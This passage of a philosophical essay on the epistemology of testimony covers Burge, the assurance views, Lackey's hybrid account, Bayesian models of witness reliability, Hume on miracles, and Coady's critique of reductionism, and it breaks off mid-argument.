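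The third seems the most damaging. Burge supports his claim about reason's function by pointing out that reasons for belief don't depend on what the believer wants. Two rival scientists looking at the same result have the same reason to accept it, even if only one stands to win a prize. A wife who ignores the evidence of her husband's affair because the truth would ruin her life is irrational in at least one respect. Graham agrees, but he thinks these examples show only that reason should give me the truth whatever my interests are, not that it should make me pass the truth on to you.

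Graham explains the difference with a comparison from David Owens. Someone who believes against the evidence because it suits him is being irrational, but someone who takes a nap because she wants rest more than fresh air is not. Speaking is an action, like napping, so a person who weighs her reasons for honesty against her reasons for lying, and then lies, may have made no error in reasoning. Burge could reply that assertions are special because they express beliefs, but Graham considers this and isn't persuaded, because assertions are still actions.

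Graham still doesn't reject the Acceptance Principle. He thinks speakers are usually sincere and hearers may take them at their word. But if the nature of reason doesn't explain why speakers are sincere, the explanation probably lies in contingent facts about human social life. In that case, the same right doesn't obviously extend to what Martians say.

Burge once made a bolder claim, that some beliefs formed by testimony are justified without any contribution from experience. He compared hearing a message to seeing the symbols of a mathematical proof. A reader has to see the symbols to follow the proof, but seeing them isn't part of what proves the theorem. By 2011 he had withdrawn the claim, though he still held that the reliability of testimony has its basis in reason.

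### When a speaker gives her word

Reid and Burge both compare testimony with sources such as perception and memory. Defenders of the *assurance view* think this comparison leaves out the relationship between speaker and listener. On their view, someone who tells you something gives you her guarantee that it is true, and that guarantee helps to justify your belief even though it is not evidence.

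*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) develops J. L. Austin's comparison between saying "I know" and making a promise. In both cases the speaker entitles other people to rely on her and can be responsible if this gets them into trouble. In Hinchman's example, a woman tells a man who looks as if he needs to know the time that it is noon, but he doesn't regard her words as any reason to think so. She could fairly feel slighted. If he had only overheard her telling somebody else, he could ignore her without slighting her. He also wouldn't slight her if he had just seen her bang her watch on a lamp-post, because he would then be doubting the watch.

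Hinchman explains the difference by saying that telling someone something invites the listener's trust. On his definition, the speaker intends the listener to gain a reason to believe her simply by recognising that intention. If she merely says something in front of him, he may still treat her words as evidence, but she has not invited him to rely on her. If he accepts an invitation and is later challenged, he is entitled to ask her for a reason to believe what she told him. If she can't give one, he can complain that she misled him.

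Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, similarly distinguishes believing a speaker from believing her statement. He argues that a speaker makes her words a reason for belief by openly taking responsibility for their truth, and that this kind of reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence. A fingerprint is evidence that someone was in an ice cream shop whether or not he meant to leave it, whereas a speaker's assurance counts in favour of what she says only because she intended it to.

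Nobody can give an assurance by accident, but that doesn't show that assurances aren't evidence. Nobody can sign a contract by accident either, and a signature is still good evidence that the signer agreed to the terms.

A reviewer of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, asks in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews why believing someone who says a shop closes early should give the hearer a *good* reason to think it does. Lackey's eavesdropper example makes this question hard to avoid. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn secretly listens in. She knows as much about your friend as you do, she is just as good at judging testimony, and neither of you has any reason for doubt. Your friend has given an assurance only to you, yet it is hard to see how your belief could be any better supported than hers.

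A defender can point out that if the shop is shut, you may complain to your friend and Evelyn may not. But this only affects what each of you can demand of your friend, and it doesn't make you any more likely to find the shop open. People are probably more careful when they know they will have to answer for what they say, but that makes your friend's willingness to answer for her claim ordinary evidence, which Evelyn also has.

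Moran can give a more modest reply, since he allows that an assurance by itself gives the hearer only *a* reason, and that background conditions determine whether it is a good one. This is more plausible, but the conditions that make the reason good, such as the speaker being well informed, would seem to make what Evelyn overhears just as worthy of belief.

Hinchman's definition also requires a lot of the listener. He has to recognise what the speaker intends him to gain by recognising her intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites research suggesting that most children can't think about other people's thoughts in this layered way until they are about five or six, and that many autistic people can do so only much later, if at all. Both groups can surely learn from their parents before then. The assurance view therefore explains what speakers owe the people they address better than it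 explains what justifies belief.

### Lackey's two-sided account

Lackey's own view is a hybrid. She thinks that justification by testimony requires something from each person:

- The speaker must in fact be a reliable source.
- The hearer must have some reasons, not themselves based on testimony, that make it *not irrational* to rely on her.

On Lackey's view, the hearer's positive reasons can be much weaker than reductionists have usually demanded, because those reasons don't have to justify the belief by themselves. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel may have enough reason to believe him if he looks as though he knows the area. Lackey also cites psychological studies to argue that even infants can appreciate positive reasons, so she doesn't think requiring them excludes young children.

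To show that the hearer has to contribute something, Lackey describes Quinn, who is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin, who is moving to Brooklyn and certainly knows it, tells Quinn so. But Quinn would have believed him even with overwhelming evidence that he was lying or joking, so Lackey denies that Quinn knows about the move. If Presumptive Right includes the alertness that Goldberg and Henderson require, it need not license Quinn's belief. The case therefore supports a condition on the hearer, but not necessarily a requirement of positive reasons.

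Her condition on the speaker is more unusual. Many philosophers have thought that testimony passes knowledge on much as memory preserves it. On this view, nobody can learn from a speaker what the speaker doesn't know, just as nobody can remember what she never knew. Lackey offers two cases against this view.

In the first case, a creationist teacher called Stella has read the textbooks on evolution but doesn't believe them. In a biology lesson she tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils believe her, and they seem to come to know something that Stella herself doesn't know, since she doesn't believe it. She is a good source because she reliably says what is in the textbooks.

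Stella is the person the pupils have to assess, even if one could argue that they are really learning from the people who wrote the textbooks, who do believe what they wrote. Fricker's trustworthy speaker has to be sincere, and Stella isn't sincere about evolution. A pupil who judged her sincerity by reading her face might notice her discomfort and reject an accurate lesson. Checking her statements against the textbook would show the pupil that they were correct.

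In Lackey's second case, a speaker believes what she says but isn't justified in believing it. Persia's eye doctor tells her that his drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time the drops don't affect her. She ignores the warning for no good reason, sees a badger in the car park and believes her eyes. The warning is an undefeated defeater, so her belief isn't justified. Later she tells a friend about the badger. He knows nothing about the drops and has good reason to trust her, so he is justified in believing her, and Lackey concludes that he comes to know there was a badger although Persia didn't.

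This second case is less convincing than the first. Persia's eyes were working well, but she ignores reliable warnings about her eyesight. On most days when a good doctor gave her such a warning, she would have reported a badger just as confidently, though she might well have been looking at a dog. Whether she was a reliable source for her friend depends on whether we count only how well she saw that afternoon or also how she decides when to trust her sight.

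Requiring the speaker to be reliable creates another difficulty, which David Barnett has raised for theories of this general kind. Suppose Rebecca tells you that traffic is bad on one motorway and Umar tells you that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar isn't, but you have no reason to trust one over the other. If only reliable speakers can give you justification, you are justified in believing Rebecca and not Umar, even though their reports look equally good to you. That seems wrong if justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold. It seems more plausible that *knowledge* requires a reliable speaker, since Wilma didn't know where Barney was when Fred had invented his story.

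### Perrine's reply on the alien notebook

Lackey's main argument that hearers need reasons to accept testimony uses a case in which someone finds an alien's notebook. She thinks the finder shouldn't believe what it says, even without a defeater. The notebook looks like a diary in English, but the aliens might use "not" to affirm things, or the text might be their science fiction.

Perrine agrees with Lackey that the finder, Sam, doesn't know what happened to the aliens, but disagrees about why. Sam is an ordinary adult with long experience of how testimony goes wrong. When he reads something by a human being, he knows from that experience that these strange possibilities are extremely unlikely. He has no experience of aliens to rule them out here, and he knows it. Sam therefore *ought* to doubt the notebook, and a doubt that a hearer ought to have is a defeater. If Perrine is right, Lackey's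 case meets both conditions for losing a default right to believe, and is not a case in which the hearer never had that right.

Lackey could answer that Sam has no evidence that this alien is unreliable. Perrine accepts this, but points out that it can be right to doubt a source without having enough evidence to call it unreliable. A more serious objection is that Perrine has brought back the demand for positive reasons, by treating a lack of evidence that the alien is reliable as a reason to doubt it. Perrine replies that the lack of evidence isn't enough by itself to justify doubt. Sam also has to know that the source is radically new to him and that testimony can fail in many ways.

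Perrine changes the case twice to show that both are needed. In one version, Sam finds an English diary about people eaten by tigers in Asia and doesn't know that an alien wrote it. In the other, Sam is four years old and thinks that an alien dropped the book, but knows very little about how testimony goes wrong. He thinks that Sam gains knowledge in both versions, assuming that the diary is true and its author is reliable.

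The second version oddly implies that a four-year-old can learn something from the notebook that his mother, reading over his shoulder, cannot. Perrine accepts this and says that the standards rise as people learn more about testimony. That isn't absurd, since learning about hidden dangers can take away a justification that someone unaware of them still has. The view also lets non-reductionists explain the change between childhood and adulthood, which Fricker's exception left open.

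But Perrine's reply brings him close to Fricker's view. Every normal adult knows many ways in which testimony can fail, so whenever an adult recognises that a source is radically new to her, she will need some evidence about the source before she may believe it. The remaining disagreement between Perrine and Fricker is mostly about what supports the belief once the doubts have gone. Perrine holds that the speaker's word still supports it, and that background knowledge has the "defensive role" of keeping the doubts away.

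### What each view makes of a check

A reductionist holds that a hearer needs independent evidence to be justified in believing what a speaker says. The fan may already have enough evidence about his friend, in which case he wouldn't need to watch a recording of the match. With a complete stranger, he may have too little, and his belief might be reasonable only if he checks it.

For a non-reductionist, the recording adds to a justification that the fan already has, even when the report comes from the stranger. Burge says of such cases that empirical reasons "simply reinforce and overdetermine the default entitlement". Checks serve a different purpose when there is a defeater. Suppose somebody warns the fan that the stranger tells everyone their team won, and the fan then discovers that the warning was about another man. He has learned nothing new about the match, but he can take the stranger's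 word again. He could instead settle the result by watching the recording, but he would then be relying on the recording, and his doubt about the stranger could remain.

Robert Audi and Plantinga distinguish testimony from more basic sources because we can test what people say by looking for ourselves, whereas we can't test perception without using perception. Graham replies that one source can correct another without being what justifies it. People also use testimony to check their senses, as when someone sees something very strange and asks the person next to her whether they see it too. So even if a check can overturn a report, that doesn't prove the report needed checking.

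On Lackey's account, a hearer needs some independent support, but only enough that trusting the speaker isn't irrational. Any stronger check gives her more evidence about whether the speaker is reliable, but it can't make an unreliable speaker reliable. So if she confirms one of Umar's traffic reports by looking at the road, what she sees justifies her belief.

Assurance theorists can also accept that checking gives a hearer more evidence. But if he refuses to believe the speaker until he has checked, he has turned down her invitation to trust her. In Hinchman's example, a woman tells a man that it is noon. If he won't believe it until he has looked at the station clock, he may end up with a better reason to believe it, but he hasn't taken her word for it.

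## How much an independent check is worth

The man who was told that it was noon gains evidence by looking at the station clock, and probability theory can measure how much. Both reductionists and non-reductionists can use probability theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Owen, Sobel and Alvin Goldman have used it to explain how a hearer can acquire positive reasons for believing a speaker.

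### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the probability that a person gives to a claim. She starts with a *prior*, her probability for the claim before she gets the evidence. She then calculates the likelihood ratio by dividing how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true by how probable it would be if the claim were false. She multiplies her old odds on the claim by this ratio to get her new odds.

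In symbols, let A be the claim and E the evidence, and let P(A | E) be the probability of A given E. Then:

P(A | E) / P(not A | E) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | not A)]

McGrew's *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* gives an example in which a scientific hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.1, and an observation is ten times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The observation raises the odds of the hypothesis from 1:9 to 10:9, so its probability rises to just over one half.

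A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless, because it was equally likely to turn up whether or not the claim is true. Evidence can be useful even if it was unlikely to turn up. The card with an Arkansas postmark that backed up Mary's word about where Joan was is an example. Most travellers don't send cards, so suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of getting one this week is only 20% if Joan is there and 0.1% if she isn't. The ratio is then 200, which makes the card very strong evidence. If Joan tends to have friends post misleading letters for her, the chance of getting the card without a visit might be 10%, and the ratio would be only 2.

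Two people can agree on how much a check is worth and still disagree about the claim, because they started with different probabilities. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises a probability of 0.5 to about 0.91, but raises 0.001 to only about 0.01.

### A source that may not be reliable

A speaker's report is also evidence, so it has a likelihood ratio. But the hearer often doesn't know how reliable the speaker is, which makes the ratio hard to estimate. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann built a simple model of this problem for scientific instruments, and it works for speakers as well.

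They assume that a source is either fully reliable or fully unreliable, and that we don't know which. A reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable source pays no attention to the truth and in effect answers at random. The model needs three numbers:

- h is the prior probability of the claim;
- r is the chance that the source is reliable;
- a is the chance that an unreliable source asserts the claim anyway.

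If the claim is true, a reliable source will certainly assert it and an unreliable one might, so the chance of a report is r + a(1−r). If the claim is false, only an unreliable source will assert it, and the chance is a(1−r). Putting these into Bayes' rule gives:

P(claim | report) = h(r + a(1−r)) / (hr + a(1−r))

Suppose a stranger tells a fan that his team won last night. The team wins three matches in ten, so h = 0.3, and let r and a both be 0.5. The numerator is then 0.225 and the denominator is 0.4, so the probability that the team won rises from 0.3 to 0.56.

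The same report makes the stranger *less* credible. The probability that he is reliable falls from 0.5 before he spoke to hr / (hr + a(1−r)) = 0.375 afterward. A reliable stranger would announce a win only if there had been one, which happens 30% of the time, while an unreliable stranger would announce one 50% of the time. In general, the likelihood ratio for the source's reliability is h/a, so credibility falls whenever h is below a.

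Changing a while keeping h at 0.3 and r at 0.5 shows how much depends on it:

| Chance that an unreliable stranger announces a win (a) | Probability that the team won, after the report | Probability that the stranger is reliable, after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

In the bottom row, the stranger might be someone who tells everyone their team won. His report is still some evidence of a win, because there was an even chance that he didn't do this.

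Suppose the fan watches a recording and sees that his team did win. He no longer needs the stranger's word about this match, but the probability that the stranger is reliable also rises to r / (r + a(1−r)), or 0.67. If the stranger reports another win next week, and the team again has a 0.3 chance of winning, the report raises the probability of a win to 0.68, compared with 0.56 after the first report. Checking a claim is therefore useful partly because it helps the fan judge later claims he can't check.

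If the recording shows that the team lost, the stranger's credibility drops to zero, because the model assumes that reliable sources never make mistakes. That is too harsh, since a good reporter can misread her notes once. The model also assumes that unreliable people are guessing, when many of them deceive deliberately. A liar may tell the truth on small matters so that people will believe him on a large one, and then checking the small matters misleads the hearer.

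Another assumption is that the truth of the claim doesn't affect whether the source is reliable. This is usually fine, but it fails if a man tells you that he hasn't slept for three nights, because going that long without sleep would make him less reliable.

### Asking again, or asking someone else

The fan could also ask a second stranger, who doesn't know what the first one said. If this stranger also says that the team won, and the same numbers apply to him, the probability of a win rises from 0.56 to 0.79. The probability that the first stranger is reliable also rises, from 0.375 to 0.53, slightly above its original value. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, describes this as agreement between independent witnesses "giving back" credibility that one of them had lost.

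People seem to reason in roughly this way. When Madsen, Pilditch and colleagues gave participants reports supporting an unlikely hypothesis, the participants at first thought less of the source, then thought better of it as more supporting reports came in.

Bovens and Hartmann show that a second favourable report is sometimes worth more from the same source than from a new one. In their model, a report from a new source is worth more only if (1−r)(1−a) is less than one half. If r and a are both 0.2, with h still at 0.3, two favourable reports raise the probability of the claim to 0.68 if they come from different sources and to 0.76 if they come from the same one. An unreliable source with a low value of a rarely gives a favourable report, so two in a row are good evidence that the source is reliable.

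But this result depends on an unreliable source giving a fresh answer each time. A faulty instrument might do that, but a person who has invented a football score will normally stick to it, so asking him again gives a likelihood ratio close to 1, however firmly he repeats himself.

Bovens and Hartmann also found that when a source confirms a second prediction of a hypothesis, we can end up less confident in the hypothesis than we were after the first confirmation. This happens mainly when we didn't trust the source much initially, unreliable sources usually give favourable answers, and the predictions are unlikely to hold even if the hypothesis is true. The second favourable answer then mostly suggests that the source says yes to everything.

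### Hume's maxim on miracles

Reports of miracles combine a very low h with sources who may be unreliable. Hume defined a miracle as a breach of a law of nature, and held that testimony can't establish one unless its falsehood would be an even greater miracle. He added that "there never was a miraculous event established on so full an evidence".

On a natural reading, the maxim follows directly from Bayes' rule. The event is more likely than not, given the testimony, only if

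P(A) × P(E | A) > P(not A) × P(E | not A)

The left side is the chance that the miracle happens and the witness reports it, and the right side is the chance that it doesn't happen and the witness reports it anyway. This is true, but it is equally true of a report that it rained on Tuesday, so it gives no special reason to reject miracles. John Earman, one of Hume's harshest modern critics, complains that Hume's principles, once spelled out, are "vapid, specious, or at variance with actual scientific practice".

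People have often taken Hume to make the stronger claim that we should compare the improbability of the event with how often the witness is wrong. The main objection is that we rightly believe reports of very improbable events all the time. Victor Reppert, on the website Internet Infidels, gives the example of a newspaper report that he has won the lottery. His chance of winning is smaller than the share of the paper's reports that are wrong, so the stronger rule would have us disbelieve the paper, whoever it named as the winner.

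Suppose the lottery has a million tickets and the paper prints the wrong winner once in 10,000 draws. When it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to print any of the 999,999 losing tickets. So if a given ticket lost, the chance that the paper would print it is only about one in ten billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore about ten billion, and the report has a 99.99% chance of being right. The ticket's tiny prior makes no difference, because the paper, if mistaken, was about as unlikely to print that particular ticket.

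But if the paper always names the editor's nephew when it makes a mistake, and today it names the nephew, the probability that he really won is only about 1%. The lottery and the error rate are the same as before, but a false report naming him is now much more likely.

In an ordinary lottery, the chance that a given ticket wins (Bovens and Hartmann's h) equals the chance that an unreliable source would name it (their a), so naming a winner doesn't make the source any less credible. McGrew makes the same point about events that are improbable only because the report is so specific. Miracles are different because unreliable people do tell miracle stories. Hume thought they enjoy the surprise and wonder of such stories, so a would be much larger than h.

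Suppose a miracle has a prior probability of one in a million, the witness has a 90% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness would tell this story 1% of the time. After hearing him, we should give the miracle a probability of about one in 1,100. We should also lower the probability that he is reliable from 90% to about the same figure. J. L. Mackie pointed out that much depends on whether the hearer already believes in a God who might intervene. Someone who initially gave the miracle one chance in a hundred would be about 90% sure of it after hearing the same witness.

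### Tall tales

Robert Fogelin defended Hume by arguing that we have a "reverse method" for judging testimony. We believe a reliable person who tells us something ordinary, but if the same person tells us something fantastic, we may conclude that he isn't as reliable as we thought. Fogelin's example is a report that George W. Bush has been seen walking a tightrope over his swimming pool, which most people would take for a hoax or a misunderstood metaphor.

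McGrew objects that a report can make a witness look worse and still support what he says. In the football case, the stranger's report made the win more probable and the stranger less credible. Before a friend tells us an amazing story, we usually assume that nothing amazing has happened and that he won't lie. Once he tells it, at least one of those assumptions is probably wrong, and each is more likely to be wrong than before. For example, the one-in-a-million miracle above becomes nearly a thousand times more probable after the testimony, although it is still very improbable.

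Fogelin also describes a man called Henry, who says that he met Woody Allen in a bookshop, sat next to Desmond Tutu on a flight to London, got stuck in a lift with Cindy Crawford, and so on. Any one of these stories might be true, but after enough of them nobody believes any. Fogelin thinks this is simply because it is extremely improbable that they all happened, and so we should treat a miracle story the same way.

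McGrew's calculation suggests a different explanation. Each story supports only its own meeting, but they all support the idea that Henry makes things up. For illustration, she gives each meeting a prior of 0.01 and gives the same prior to Henry being an extravagant liar. She assumes he would tell a story with probability 0.8 if it happened or if he is a liar, and otherwise wouldn't tell it. One story then makes the meeting and the lying each about 50% probable. A second story raises the probability that he is a liar to 99% and lowers the probability of the first meeting to about 2%.

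So Henry's case doesn't show that a low prior alone can make testimony worthless. McGrew is right about that, but her argument only partly answers Hume, because a hearer who accepts all of it may still think a single report of a miracle is far more likely to be false than true.

### Witnesses who agree

Several witnesses can provide much stronger evidence than one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that somebody draws a card from a pack numbered 1 to 100, and Ann and Ben each try to name it. Each is right only 30% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other 99 numbers. If Ann says 54, the probability that the card was 54 is 0.30. If Ben also says 54, without any influence from Ann, the probability rises to about 0.95.

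Ann and Ben are both right 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). They are both wrong 49% of the time, but Ben then has only a 1 in 99 chance of giving the same wrong number as Ann, so they agree on a wrong answer about 0.5% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right about 95% of the time, although each alone is right only 30% of the time.

This calculation assumes *conditional independence*. If A is the claim, E₁ is Ann's report of it and E₂ is Ben's, their reports are conditionally independent when both of these equations hold:

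P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

Once we know whether the card was 54, learning what Ann said doesn't change how likely Ben is to say 54. If we don't know what the card was, hearing Ann say 54 should still make us expect Ben to say it, since they may both have seen it. But the card must be the only connection between their reports.

If Ben always copies Ann, his agreement adds nothing, and the probability that the card was 54 stays at 0.30, the same as on Ann's word alone. If he copies her half the time and otherwise decides for himself, the probability is about 0.36. Even if he copies her only one time in ten, it is about 0.60. Two people so rarely choose the same wrong number independently that even a low rate of copying makes copying the most likely explanation of a shared mistake.

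Wittgenstein describes someone who buys several copies of the same newspaper to check that what it says is true. The extra copies add no evidence, just as Ben's word adds none to Ann's if he always copies her. Two different newspapers that printed the same agency report would be no better as a check, though the reader might not notice that they shared a source. Experts who merely follow one another don't add independent evidence either.

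Sources can fail to be independent even if neither has heard what the other said. In Bovens and Hartmann's work, as Claveau describes it, pieces of evidence are varied to the extent that they don't share possible reasons for being unreliable. Claveau counts OPERA and ICARUS, two experiments that tested whether neutrinos travel faster than light, as only partly independent. Both groups timed neutrinos from the same beam, so a mistake about the beam could have misled both, but a fault in one group's detector would not have affected the other group's measurements.

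### How far numbers can go

In 1838, the computing pioneer Charles Babbage argued against Hume by showing how the evidence of independent witnesses multiplies. Richard Swinburne gives the result in his review of Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure*. Suppose that a trillion people have died and none has come back to life, and that we estimate the chance that the next one will at about one in a trillion. If eleven independent witnesses, each truthful 99 times in 100, all say that this person came back, they are probably right. If each witness contributes a likelihood ratio of 99, seven would be enough.

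Babbage's arithmetic is correct, but eleven witnesses to a wonder are unlikely to be independent enough. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the group would settle on this false story together. Then the likelihood ratio for their combined testimony can't be more than a million, however many witnesses there are and however truthful each one normally is, and that is far too small to overcome odds of a trillion to one. To use Babbage's result, a believer in the miracle would need to show that the witnesses almost certainly hadn't influenced each other, which is hard when they knew each other and talked about what they had seen.

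Independent agreement can also make an odd story more convincing than an ordinary one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. If Ann and Ben's pack has only ten cards, their agreement makes the number they name about 62% probable. With a hundred cards the probability is 95%, and with a thousand it is over 99%, even though any particular number is less likely to begin with in a larger pack. The more wrong answers there are, the less likely two people are to agree on one by accident. This works only if false witnesses have no reason to choose the same odd story. If a rumour has been going round the village for weeks, two people might both repeat it without having seen anything.

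### Witnesses with no credibility of their own

In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic statement of the value of agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his discussion of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each report may do little to confirm the story, and the story may be improbable. But if the witnesses were not telling the truth, they would be extremely unlikely to all choose the same story out of so many possible ones.

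Lewis wanted to know whether memories, like witnesses' reports, could support each other by fitting together, and he thought they could only if each had some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour, who defended the view that beliefs can be justified by how well they cohere, said that Lewis's own example of the witnesses showed otherwise. He thought that if the witnesses were independent, enough agreement would lead us to conclude that they were telling the truth, even if no single report had any credibility of its own.

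Michael Huemer in 1997, and Erik Olsson more generally in 2002, argued that BonJour was wrong. A report has no credibility of its own if hearing it doesn't change the probability of the claim, so that P(A | E₁) = P(A). Its likelihood ratio is then 1. If two such reports are conditionally independent, their combined ratio is the product of their separate ratios, which is 1 × 1 = 1. The claim is no more probable than before, however many such witnesses agree.

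A source can be wrong most of the time and still have some credibility. Ann is wrong 70% of the time, but her word raises the probability of 54 from 0.01 to 0.30. She would have no credibility if she were right only 1% of the time, as she would be by guessing. If two independent guessers both say 54, its probability stays at 0.01.

In *Against Coherence* (reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), Olsson applies this result to C. A. J. Coady's attempt to justify belief in testimony by its coherence. If Olsson is right, agreement alone can't make reports credible when none of them has any credibility to begin with. In *Can we trust our memories?*, Olsson and Shogenji (2004) separate this negative claim of Lewis's from his positive one, that agreement among independent items can add a good deal of credibility when each already has some.

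Huemer has since changed his mind about what his proof shows. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he points out that the proof relied on conditional independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now thinks a different condition better captures what we ordinarily mean by independent witnesses. This condition requires only that, after the first witness has reported the claim, the second is more likely to report it if it is true than if it is false.

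A made-up case shows why the choice matters. Suppose two people have seen the same numbered card. There is a 1% chance that both are honest and a 99% chance that both are liars, each of whom picks a false number at random without consulting the other. If one of them says 54, the probability that the card is 54 stays at 0.01, where it was before. If both say 54, the probability rises to 0.50, because two liars would seldom pick the same false number.

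Neither person has copied the other, yet their reports aren't conditionally independent. If the card was 54 and one of them says so, that person must be honest, and so the other must be honest too. Their agreement is evidence about whether they are honest, which no single report could provide. BonJour was therefore partly right, though Olsson's proof is correct given its assumptions. But the hearer must still start by thinking there is some chance that the two are honest. If he were certain that they were liars, their agreement would tell him only that the card was not 54.

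## Whether testimony can be checked without relying on testimony

To judge a stranger's report, a hearer needs some idea of how often strangers are right. Global reductionists say she can get it from experience, by comparing what people have told her with what she has found to be true. C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony: A Philosophical Study* (1992) that nobody has enough experience of the right kind to do this.

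### Coady's dilemma

Suppose a hearer tries to work out what share of what people tell her is true. Most of what she knows about the world came from other people, so if she checks their reports against everything she knows, she is relying on testimony to show that testimony is reliable. If she uses only what she has observed for herself, she can check very few reports. Coady points out that many people have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood, let alone made the observations which show that the stars are very far away. Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, calls this the circular-or-scarce objection.

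Hume seems to have overlooked the difficulty. He wrote that a dead man's return to life has "never been observed in any age or country", but he could know what people in other ages and countries had observed only through reports. Peter Lipton defends Hume on several points in *The Epistemology of Testimony* (1998) but concedes this one to Coady.

Some reductionists appeal to human nature instead. They argue that people who say false things tend to lose their reputations, and most people want to keep theirs, so a hearer can expect the truth even from speakers she has never checked. Shogenji replies that this argument faces the same dilemma. The hearer may have seen a few liars disgraced, but she knows what generally happens to liars mostly from what others have told her.

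Lipton considers how a hearer might justify trusting many people after checking only a few. The hearer first confirms that her acquaintances are reliable, then trusts their judgement about whom to believe, including people she will never meet, and those people's judgement about others. Lipton doubts that so few first-hand checks can support so much. If each person in such a chain has a 90% chance of being right about the next, the chance that six such judgements are all right is only about 53%.

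James Van Cleve argues that firsthand checks of testimony are common. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says he has confirmed that the Grand Canyon and the Taj Mahal exist, and has found beer in the fridge or a toilet down the hall thousands of times after someone told him where to look. He thinks it doesn't matter that he has checked only a small share of his beliefs, as long as most of his checks succeeded. Pollsters also generalize from a small sample, but they try to choose a representative one, and Van Cleve's consists largely of things that are easy to check.

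Coady also asks how the hearer can sort reports into kinds before counting successes. She can't tell by looking who is an expert, so she can't compile a record for experts without relying on testimony. If she sorts by subject, the same report may count as medical, geographical or simply empirical, and each kind may have a different record. Lipton is less impressed by the problem with subjects, because anything we observe belongs to many kinds and we still learn from experience. The problem with experts is harder to dismiss, though it affects only categories that a hearer can't recognise for herself.

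### Could most reports turn out to be false?

In his *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony*, Charles Pigden explains that Coady's other, more ambitious argument depends on the principle that experience can confirm a claim only if it could also refute it. Coady argues that experience could never show testimony to be generally false, and therefore can't show it to be generally true either.

To explain why, Coady imagines visitors to a community of Martians who believe they have worked out some of the Martians' words. But whenever the Martians seem to report on things out of their own sight, the visitors, who have a better view, can see that what the Martians seem to say is false. Coady asks what reason the visitors would then have to believe that the Martians were making reports at all. The visitors might equally well have misunderstood the words, or the Martians might have been singing.

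If this is right, a hearer can't collect reports first and check afterwards whether they are mostly true. Shogenji quotes a similar argument from a 1993 paper by Stevenson. Someone learning an unfamiliar language can discover that a sound means "that is bitter" only by noticing that people make it when they taste things the learner finds bitter too. The learner seems to have to assume that speakers are mostly right before he can understand them.

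*Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* notes that Coady drew on Wittgenstein. He also drew on the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret a speaker only if we assume she shares most of our beliefs. Davidson called this the principle of charity. To get from shared beliefs to true ones, he imagined an interpreter who knows everything. This interpreter would also have to share most of the speaker's beliefs, and since all of the interpreter's beliefs are true, most of the speaker's would be true as well.

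Coady accepts roughly the first half of this argument but rejects the part about the all-knowing interpreter. Lipton also rejects that part, and asks why we shouldn't instead imagine an interpreter whose beliefs are mostly false. If that interpreter agreed with the speaker, they would both be mostly wrong.

Even if most of a speaker's beliefs have to be true, most of what she says might not be. Elizabeth Fricker made this objection, and Jonathan Adler develops it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hardly anyone states the beliefs that everyone must share, such as "there is an earth" and "bacteria do not study physics". People usually speak to tell others something new to them, and speakers are more likely to be wrong about such things.

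Peter Graham describes a community whose members are honest and understand each other, but whose memory or perception is so poor that most of their beliefs about anything beyond their immediate surroundings are false. Pigden adds a community that habitually lies to outsiders about its religion. Anthropologists can understand what its members say whether or not they realise it is false. So understanding people may require them to be mostly right about what everyone present can observe, but not about distant events or religion. Coady limits the agreement needed for communication to what is evident and observable, so even if his argument works, it supports trust in only some testimony.

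The argument also doesn't show that Hume's project is impossible. Coady takes Hume to be committed to the possibility that all testimony is false, but Lipton points out that it can't all be false, because people contradict each other. When one witness says the door was locked and another says it wasn't, one of them must be right. A court can still assess both witnesses without assuming in advance that either is truthful.

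Suppose a hearer checked report after report and every one seemed to be false. She could conclude that she didn't understand these people, or that they weren't reporting anything, even if Coady is right that she shouldn't conclude she had found a great deal of false testimony. Lipton compares this with the claim that electrons have negative charge. If negative charge is part of what "electron" means, no experiment could discover an electron without it, but experiments could still have shown that there are no electrons. Similarly, the hearer's checks could have failed to support the reports, even if she wouldn't have described the result as false testimony.

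### Credibility as a hypothesis

Shogenji's defence of reductionism starts by distinguishing two senses of "assume". To assume something can mean to believe it unless contrary evidence turns up, which he calls a presumption, or to treat it as a hypothesis and see what follows. A mathematician who assumes that there is a largest prime number in order to derive a contradiction doesn't believe that there is one. Shogenji agrees that an interpreter has to assume that speakers are generally credible, but only as a hypothesis. A reductionist can do that without believing anyone in advance.

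In Shogenji's argument, the interpreter can use only his own perception and memory, but not memories of what other people have told him. Shogenji assumes that perception and memory are credible. The interpreter doesn't have to be able to do the reasoning himself, because Shogenji wants to show only that the interpreter's evidence *could* justify his trust.

Suppose the interpreter hears a speaker use the word "amer". Shogenji's reasoning goes like this:

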